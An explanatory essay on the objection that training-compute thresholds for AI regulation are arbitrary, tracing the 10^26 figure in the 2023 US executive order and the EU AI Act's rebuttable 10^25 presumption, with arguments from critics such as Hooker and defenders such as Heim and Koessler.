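# The objection that training-compute thresholds for AI regulation are arbitrary

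## What a training-compute threshold is and what critics say is wrong with it

A training-compute threshold is a legal test that picks out AI models by the amount of arithmetic their developers used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold have duties that other developers do not, such as reporting to a government or testing for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set it at 10^26, and California, New York and Illinois now have laws that use the same figure. All of these rules target frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

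Critics have called training-compute thresholds arbitrary almost since they first appeared. Critics use the word to make several different objections, and judging those objections requires some knowledge of what the thresholds measure.

### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training a language model takes an enormous number of them. The computer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers stored inside it) to reduce that error. Training compute is the total number of operations this process takes.

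Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers quote speed in operations per second, written FLOP/s, and journalists have confused the two measures. In September 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a rate far beyond any computer in existence. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of those chips would need about a year to reach 10^26.

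For language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per token. There are about two when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameter. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, treats the formula as the standard approximation and applies it to a table of open models.

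Meta's Llama 3.1 is a useful example because Meta published all the figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, matching the total Meta reports. That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Smaller open models use far less compute. In the *UberWeb* table, Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the European threshold.

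Two details complicate the calculation. First, some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*), so counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23. Second, after the main training run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and sharpen particular skills. The European law counts the compute used for this later work. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the total, though they accept that such work can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

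At 2024 prices, a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million to $100 million in computing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, set out the arithmetic in March 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and assumed that a well-run training job gets 40% of that speed. One chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $69 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and breakdowns, which gives $104 million. The same method gives $10.4 million for a 10^25 run.

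His assumptions were fairly generous. When Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what two Chinese companies had spent, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, they assumed about half the peak speed he did, a utilisation of 15% to 35%, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those inputs put the cost of a 10^26 run between $120 million and $560 million. These figures cover only the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on final runs for models it released.

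### Why lawmakers thought compute tracks capability

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws. As developers train models with more compute, parameters and data, a model's loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, and a more able model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are all inexact. Capability does not always improve smoothly as loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that, while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Parameter counts would be an even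 worse measure. With only 70 billion parameters, Google's Chinchilla improved on earlier models because Google trained it on more data, and CSET's *Scaling AI* concludes from such cases that compute is the better basis for comparison.

### The four complaints

Critics say that a training-compute threshold measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's danger, misses capable small models, catches harmless large ones, and goes out of date quickly. Any of these objections can be true while the others are false. A legislature could keep its threshold current by revising it every year and still be measuring the wrong thing. If every model trained with more than 10^26 operations were dangerous, the threshold would catch no harmless large models, but it might still miss a capable small one.

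Training a model with ten times the operations costs about ten times as much, but nobody has found a comparable rule for harm. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes this objection most fully. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found that none of the policies with a compute threshold explained why it was set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than somewhere else. She wrote that some harms do grow with model size, such as the leaking of memorised private data, but that they already appear in models far below either threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute alone doesn't determine capability, because better data and fine-tuning also raise it, and that risk depends on where people use a model and what safeguards it has, as well as on capability. Defenders of thresholds concede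 most of this. Heim and Koessler, for example, list other things that drive risk, including how many people want to misuse AI and how well a society copes with attacks. Defenders and critics disagree about how much a law can reasonably rely on a crude measure.

Hooker pointed out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they look, because they compare parameters rather than training operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can take more operations to train than a large one trained on little. Stronger evidence would be a model that falls below the threshold in operations and still matches the models above it. Such a model becomes more likely over time with better training methods and with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs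 of a stronger one.

The complaint is stronger for specialised models. Researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known toxic agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which describes the case, accepts that models in some scientific fields may need so little compute that a threshold would not restrict them in practice.

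The objection that venture capitalists pressed hardest is that thresholds also catch harmless large models. Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, asked on a podcast in 2024 what would happen if curing cancer took 10^26 operations. The example was hypothetical, since no publicly available model had crossed that line at the time. Still, supporters of thresholds accept the principle. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* grants that many large models may not pose the risks lawmakers have in mind. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if developers only have to register a model with the government, a mistake leads to some unneeded paperwork, whereas a rule against releasing certain models would require lawmakers to weigh harms and benefits carefully.

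Lawyers call these two kinds of error over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Suppose a country sets its minimum driving age at 17 to keep dangerous drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars careful sixteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about reckless forty-year-olds. Almost any numerical line has both faults to some degree, since, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. It is therefore easy to show that a compute threshold makes both kinds of error, but harder to show that it makes more of them, or more harmful ones, than some other test that regulators could actually apply.

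Another objection is that a threshold lawmakers chose to single out a handful of systems could cover hundreds within a few years. Researchers estimate that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that figure by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range for 2027 alone was wide, from about 10 to about 80, depending on investment and on how many companies compete near the front. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

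A threshold can also become too lax as it ages. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a later model can fall below the threshold despite being as capable as those it once covered. The same fixed number can therefore become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time, and Heim and Koessler admit that it is not obvious whether regulators should raise or lower it.

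Defenders answer all four complaints by calling the threshold a screening filter, an easy first test that selects models for closer examination without determining how dangerous they are. They argue that some mistakes are acceptable at this stage, provided that restrictions depend on evaluations of the model rather than on its training compute.

### Who is on which side

Published positions on these thresholds do not divide neatly into defenders who fear advanced AI and critics who do not.

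Some critics want the law to cover fewer models. Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen argued that such rules could destroy start-ups. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado calls for a definition based on capabilities, which would keep the number of covered models small as more models pass 10^26.

Other critics worry about what the threshold leaves out. Hooker objected that models already in use pose considerable risk and that the thresholds covered almost none of them. Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the reporters of the ABC News story that harms from widely used products would escape the scrutiny California was then proposing. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord, who has long written about existential risk,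 warns that a model below the threshold might match one above it if its users spend enough computation on each answer. Ord presents this as a serious problem for AI governance, whereas Horowitz dislikes the same rule for a very different reason.

Some supporters of compute thresholds think the present ones are far too high. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed that governments monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24, as Ruiloba Portilla reports. That ban would cover Qwen3-8B, which has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Supporters of a ban also disagree about where it should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which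 include specific figures. One would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25, and two above 10^27, a thousand times the lowest.

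## The 2023 United States executive order: where the figure of 10^26 came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold. Most of the order covered other subjects, such as visas for AI researchers and ways to authenticate government documents. The figure of 10^26 appears in section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that build very large models.

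### What companies had to report

The order required any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or had shown that it meant to, to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attack (Federal Register, 2023). The company also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how those were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance for these tests, the company had to report any testing it had done on certain dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

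The order defines a dual-use foundation model without mentioning compute. As quoted in Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order's Achievements*, the definition covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that experts could not yet say which models were dangerous enough to qualify. The order therefore directed Commerce to write technical conditions and update them regularly, and supplied figures to use in the meantime.

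| What the order covered | Provisional line |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 Gbit/s |

Biological sequence data consists of strings of letters representing DNA, RNA or proteins. The threshold for biological sequence models was a thousand times lower than the general one. By Clark's costing method, the lower threshold equals about $100,000 of computing. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* attributes the difference to concern about bioterrorism.

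The cluster threshold was a speed rather than a total, and about 50,000 of the H100 chips in Clark's example would reach it. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about 29 days at the 40% of full speed that Clark assumed. The threshold therefore applied to sites that could produce a covered model in roughly a month. Their owners had to report where the machines were and how much computing power they had, regardless of what the owners used them for.

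The order used 10^26 again in a provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which is the closest it came to equating a number of operations with danger. Commerce was to propose rules requiring the cloud companies to report any foreigner who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce defined those models, the order included any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

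Stanford HAI's scholars noted that a test tracking risk more closely would require cloud companies to look into their customers' data and training runs, which would raise fears of surveillance. Counting operations is cruder but less intrusive. Hooker, who dislikes compute thresholds, grants that a cloud provider might be able to infer the count itself.

### Why 10^26

Stanford HAI found that the order did not explain why compute was the default basis for scrutiny or how its drafters had chosen the values. It also found the figure of 10^26 in a paper on frontier AI regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that predates the order, though this doesn't prove that the drafters took the figure from there.

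What officials said at the time is better evidence. CIO Dive reported that, on a press call before the signing, a senior official said the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was set with the next generation of models in mind. According to MeriTalk, the official also said on that call that it would not catch systems trained by graduate students or even professors. Scharre, who attended a briefing, told Henshall that officials had set the line so that current models fell below it and the next generation of leading models would probably fall above it.

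Estimates from the research organisation Epoch fit this account. Epoch put the training compute of GPT-4, then the most capable public model, at about a fifth of 10^26 operations. It also found that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months, a pace at which a fivefold rise takes about fourteen months. So the drafters appear to have taken the largest model they knew of and picked a round number somewhat above its training compute. None of these accounts suggests that anyone had found models becoming dangerous at 10^26 operations, although the official on the press call described the figure as "a threshold of capability".

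Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, gave Henshall a rationale for separating existing models from future ones. She said a few companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and thought the systems might be dangerous, and the government was replying that it needed to know more. A threshold just above the largest existing model makes some sense for that purpose, because nobody has yet had a chance to examine the models beyond it.

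### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Understanding AI called the threshold arbitrary the day after Biden signed the order, but this was at most a mild criticism. The article predicted that the Commerce Department would replace the number with something better. Here "arbitrary" means only that the exact figure could have been different. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is hardly more worrying than one trained with 0.9 × 10^26, just as driving at 66 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 65.

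Even critics of compute thresholds accept similar thresholds in other areas. Hooker cites speed limits and blood-alcohol limits as thresholds that have worked, and Cohere adds the cut-off for low birth weight. All of these could move slightly without anyone minding. They work because speed, alcohol and birth weight have well-established links to harm.

A much more serious charge is that the number of operations is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Scholars at Stanford HAI asked why a model should attract more scrutiny because its developer had spent more on computing, rather than because of its demonstrated impact or harm. They pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and to tools for discovering toxic chemicals. They wrote that people could potentially do far more harm with these, yet training them takes much less compute. The lower threshold for biological models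 partly answered this, but it applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. It would probably not have covered MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that proposed thousands of toxic compounds, because MegaSyn designs chemical molecules. The scholars' article also contains the main defence of counting operations, which is that operations are easy to measure and "substantive risk is not".

There is also a position between these two, that compute could have some bearing on danger but nobody can tell whether the threshold belongs at 10^24 or 10^27. I think most of the real disagreement is about this possibility. If a speed limit had been chosen from anywhere between 6 and 600 miles an hour, pointing out that every limit is a little arbitrary would not justify it.

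### Hooker's case against the number

Hooker's July 2024 essay begins with the link between compute and performance. Besides the pairs already mentioned, she notes that Gemma 27B and Command R 35B, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, also beat Falcon 180B. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, she tracked the best model with 13 billion parameters or fewer submitted each day. The average score of these models rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Over the same period, a growing number of larger models scored worse than the best small one.

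Like the pairs, the leaderboard sorts models by parameters, not training operations. Hooker also says that no model in use had reached 10^26, so both models in each of her pairs were below the threshold, and none of the pairs shows a model under it matching one over it. A public leaderboard also includes many badly trained large models, but it matters more to a regulator whether the best small models can match the best large ones.

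She attributes the rise of small models to better data, techniques and architectures. Removing duplicates and low-quality text from the training data lets a model learn as much from fewer operations. Fine-tuning, distillation and the use of tools such as search engines add ability with little or no extra training compute. New architectures can entirely change the relationship between compute and ability, as the transformer did for language models. Additional compute can still improve a model, since a developer can also use cleaner data and better methods in a very large training run.

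Hooker also argues that scaling is wasteful, because bigger models improve most on rare and under-represented parts of their training data. This may give someone worried about weapons a reason to watch large models more closely, since detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen is presumably rare in ordinary text.

Her next subject is the count itself. She grants that operations have an advantage as a unit, since the total is the same whatever chips a developer uses. But the American and European rules left a good deal undefined:

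- For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, called mixtures of experts, Hooker asks whether a developer should count the training of every part or only of those active when the model answers. She would count them all.
- A company can combine several separately trained models, or feed the output of one into another. The combined system might exceed the threshold when no single model in it does.
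- One developer often releases a model that another goes on training, which makes it hard to keep a total for the whole process.
- Models that handle many languages need extra compute for each one, so they reach a threshold sooner than a model of similar ability in English alone.

A developer could avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data. The model would then face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b can work with biological sequences, although neither was trained mainly on them. Hooker also suspected that the biological threshold was too low. xTrimoPGLM, a biological model, exceeded it about sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it, but there was no clear sign that these models posed more risk than earlier ones.

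Much of this is a drafting problem. Cohere's primer, which draws on Hooker's essay, says that the difficulty of counting combined models is not insurmountable and calls for more specific rules. A regulator could specify in one sentence whether to count every expert. Better drafting would help less with the computation a model uses while answering, which Hooker also raises, because a count of training operations excludes it by design.

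I think the best part of her argument is the last, which is about prediction. To justify 10^26 scientifically, a government would need to know which dangerous abilities appear around that scale. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much more reliably than its performance on particular tasks. Each data point is a full training run, so researchers often fit these laws to fewer than a hundred points. Performance at writing code has followed a fairly predictable curve while compute grew ten-billionfold, but some other abilities have been erratic. Developers can get by with scaling laws because they mostly use them to plan the next run, whereas lawmakers need forecasts much further ahead, where the laws are least reliable.

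If Hooker is right, no government can show that 10^26 is the correct threshold, but it is less clear that a government should therefore have no threshold. Officials set this one to learn about models larger than any yet built, which doesn't require forecasting what those models will be able to do. If anything, being unable to forecast this is a reason to gather information. Hooker calls this precautionary policy. She objects that it draws scarce government expertise away from the models people already use, and that officials never said clearly which future risks they had in mind. She would prefer a threshold that changes each year and combines several measures.

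### Capability or risk?

Most of Hooker's evidence concerns how well compute indicates a model's capability. This includes the small models on the leaderboard, the advances in data and technique, and the poor record of prediction. Her questions about counting mostly concern how compute is measured.

Fewer of her points are about risk, meaning how likely a model is to cause harm given what it can do. She imagines two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the safety-trained model is much less dangerous. She also observes that a model's effects depend on the product around it, including other software and the product designers' choices.

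Cohere's primer separates the two issues more carefully, with one section on why compute is not capability and another on why capability is not risk. It compares a compute threshold to judging the dangers of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or flow through a loose live wire. It suggests that a language model that searches a historical archive presents quite different risks from a similar model that summarises hospital patients' notes.

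If the objection is that compute is a poor guide to capability, a regulator could test capability directly. Such tests would not address the objection that risk depends on use, because the same model would get the same score in the archive and the hospital. Anyone who rejects compute thresholds for that second reason should object almost as strongly to a capability threshold. Heim and Koessler avoid the problem by arguing that a compute threshold should only decide which models get a closer look.

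### "How much math you're allowed to do"

The best-known complaint about 10^26 came from venture capitalists. On a podcast quoted by ABC News, Ben Horowitz objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". He thought such rules rested on a mistaken belief that only a few big companies would ever make the most capable models, and that those companies would comply with whatever the government required. Hardcore Software's newsletter post *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published the week the order was signed, had already called the order premature and a case of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving established firms.

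The remark about math misdescribes the executive order, which did not limit how much computation anyone could do. A laboratory that needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer could have gone ahead, provided that it told the government about the training run, its security and any relevant test results. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, draws the opposite lesson from the fact that training is math. He told ABC News that training is "just numbers that are being added or multiplied together", which makes it one of the simplest things about a model to measure.

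Horowitz's point about the number of companies could turn out to be true. In 2023 a training run above the threshold cost so much that few start-ups could have attempted one. Understanding AI warned at the time that 10^26 might not be such a high bar in five or ten years, and by then a rule written for a few very large companies could apply to many smaller ones.

ABC News reported that the people who wrote these rules acknowledged the number as an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the current generation of models from the next, and the order itself treated the figure as temporary. LawAI, a legal research group that later advised California on the subject, thinks updating is perhaps the most important element of any AI policy, because a law that isn't updated will soon cover the wrong systems. The order made only weak provision for updates. It directed the Commerce Department to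 define new conditions and keep them current, but set no deadline in that clause. By September 2024, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face was saying that the metric had emerged in good faith but was already starting to become obsolete.

### How much the objection weighs against a duty to report

If a company only has to file a report, including a harmless model imposes little burden. That burden may be even smaller than early coverage suggested. Understanding AI reported that developers would have to carry out red-team tests, while DC Journal wrote that companies had to report only the tests they chose to run. The order's text supports DC Journal's reading at least for the period before NIST issued its guidance, when the requirement covered the results of testing "that the company has conducted". A company that had run no tests would still have had to describe its training runs and security.

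Still, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that companies might build models just under the threshold if they thought that reporting put their trade secrets at risk. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani made the same prediction in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, and expected a two-tier industry to result. They doubted that the threshold would do much to encourage more efficient training, since efficiency already saves developers a great deal of money.

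Missing a dangerous model is the more worrying mistake, and a reporting rule does nothing to prevent it. Narayanan and his co-authors note that once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can cheaply fine-tune it into something that behaves very differently, without having to register the result. They think a compute threshold, or any other criterion set in advance, is unlikely to predict how risky an individual model will be. But they see some value in the requirement, because the reports together could help the government understand the risks better. I find this the fairest judgement of the order, since a threshold that is a poor guide to any particular model's risk can still be a reasonable way to decide which companies should report.

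Nobody knew whether reporting would remain the only consequence. Toner told Henshall that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed its safety tests. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had said that the government would judge whether companies' precautions were enough and hold them accountable. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed the threshold as "the light-touch approach" in a comment collected in *reactions to the executive order*. But he told Henshall that he expected the government to intervene if a model was unsafe, by blocking its release or even ordering the developer to delete it. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought such action would stretch the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting duty, and could be challenged in court.

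For a duty to report, it hardly matters that the drafters could have picked 2 × 10^26 instead. The loose connection between compute and danger matters somewhat more, because the government might collect a lot of information about the wrong models. Both objections would have become much more serious if officials had started blocking models for exceeding the threshold. Before that could happen, President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts. Grok-3 came out a month later, so no released model is known to have exceeded the general threshold while the order was in force, although the duty to report applied to training runs well before any release.

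The figure remained in use after the order was revoked. Stanford HAI had predicted that other American policies might reuse it. Hooker quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the "signaling power" of the order's initial values. She thinks these values probably shaped the discussion in Europe, where lawmakers were then working out the details of the AI Act.

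## The European Union's 10^25 presumption: a threshold designed as a filter

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the American figure and attaches much heavier duties to it. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must test it, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

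The Act, however, treats training compute only as evidence that these duties apply to a model. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the regulated group, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. This is much closer than Biden's order was to the screening filter that defenders of compute thresholds describe.

### How a model enters and leaves the regulated group

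The Act gives every developer of a general-purpose AI model some basic duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. A general-purpose model is roughly one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. Heavier duties apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares models with each other and doesn't mention compute.

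The definition of high-impact capabilities is hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which tests to use and which models count as the most advanced. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the affected party shows it to be wrong, so it combines a fixed rule with room for judgement.

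The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It often has to do so before training begins, since companies reserve computing capacity well in advance. The Commission asks developers to estimate the total before the main training run and to track it afterwards. It allows the estimate to be off by 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the threshold. At the pace Epoch measured, a doubling every six months, 30% is only a little over two months of growth.

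With its notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Its most natural argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission expects the developer to support this with benchmark scores, or with forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25, which presumably helps a developer that has only just crossed it. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

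A developer seeking this exemption must still meet its duties while the Commission considers its arguments, because those duties apply from the moment the model qualifies. The Commission also won't exempt a capable model because its developer has made it safer or plans to. Hooker objected that a compute threshold treats a model with safety training like one without it. The Commission does this deliberately when it classifies models, and considers safety training later, when it checks whether the developer has reduced the risks enough.

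If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer has to notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler list the others, including the model's capabilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000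 registered business users there. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

Finally, Article 51 requires the Commission to change the 10^25 figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers in an existing law, so the EU doesn't have to pass a new law.

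### What the 2025 guidelines added

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines introduce two more compute thresholds.

One compute threshold helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission concluded that it couldn't write a precise list of the tasks such a model must perform, so it looks for more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate text or speech, or to turn a written prompt into images or video. The draft guidelines had used 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups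 had trained them purely for research.

The Commission meant 10^23 to correspond to a model with a billion parameters and a lot of training data. By the standard formula, a model of that size reaches 10^23 after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more text than Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The figure is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even if it took 10^24 operations to train, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even below 10^23. Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10^24, falls between the two European thresholds, so its developer has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

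The other new threshold applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. The European Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

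The Commission made this limit relative because a given change takes more operations on a large model than on a small one. But the limit is very permissive. A company modifying the largest Llama 3.1 would have to use nearly 1.3 × 10^25 operations before it counted as a developer. That is more than the threshold for a new model with systemic risk, and would cost about $13 million by Clark's method. The Commission admits that few modifications may qualify now, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. So the rule does little about the cheap fine-tuning of open models that worried Narayanan and his co-authors.

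The guidelines also clarify several points about counting compute that critics had raised about the American and European rules. Besides fine-tuning compute, developers must count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it merges several models into one, it must add up the compute used to train all of them. It can leave out compute used for safety testing and failed experiments.

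It can also leave out the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, which is a significant gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then distils it into a smaller one, using another 5 × 10^24 to generate the data and train the smaller model. The smaller model may have much of the parent's ability, but under the Act its training compute is only half the threshold.

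### An unchanged number and a moving definition

The figure was still 10^25 in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to that article, although the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had changed other parts of the Act earlier that month. No delegated act changing the figure had been found by early December.

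It is unclear whether any developer has successfully rebutted the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The article doesn't require it to publish its decisions on individual rebuttals.

The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a relative standard and expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve. The compute threshold has stayed the same, a mismatch that the drafters may not have intended. Heim and Koessler read the definition the same way as the Commission and concluded that the threshold would have to move with the frontier.

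They distinguished three places where a regulator could put a compute threshold:

- Above the frontier, which in 2024 meant 10^26 to 10^27 operations. The law would then cover the few models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but might miss dangerous ones that already exist. Biden's order took this approach.
- At the frontier, then 10^25 to 10^26. Such models were arguably showing early signs of dangerous abilities, and governments might want to check what companies said about them. This was the EU's choice, and in July 2024 it covered GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others.
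- Below the frontier, then 10^24 to 10^25. This leaves a margin of safety but is the most likely to burden harmless models.

Since Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, the European threshold has in effect moved from the middle position to the most cautious one, though nobody decided that it should. A company that now trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations has, on paper, a good argument that its model isn't among the most advanced. If the Commission accepts such arguments, it will in effect be updating the threshold one model at a time. If it routinely rejects them, models will in practice be classified by compute alone rather than by the definition the threshold was meant to help apply.

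### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest defence of using compute this way. They claim that training compute has six properties a regulator would want.

The most important, and they say the most controversial, is that training compute tracks risk, through the scaling laws and capabilities already described. They add that more capable models tend to attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure would harm more people.

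Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from a model's specifications or from records of the hardware used in training, and the result is a single number. Data quality, by contrast, has many dimensions, and benchmarks quickly become outdated.

Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so they can take precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. This seems the strongest of the six claims, because nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

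Outsiders can check the compute figure, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer has used without looking at the customer's data or model design. The European system relies on developers' own estimates, but outside checks would make lying riskier.

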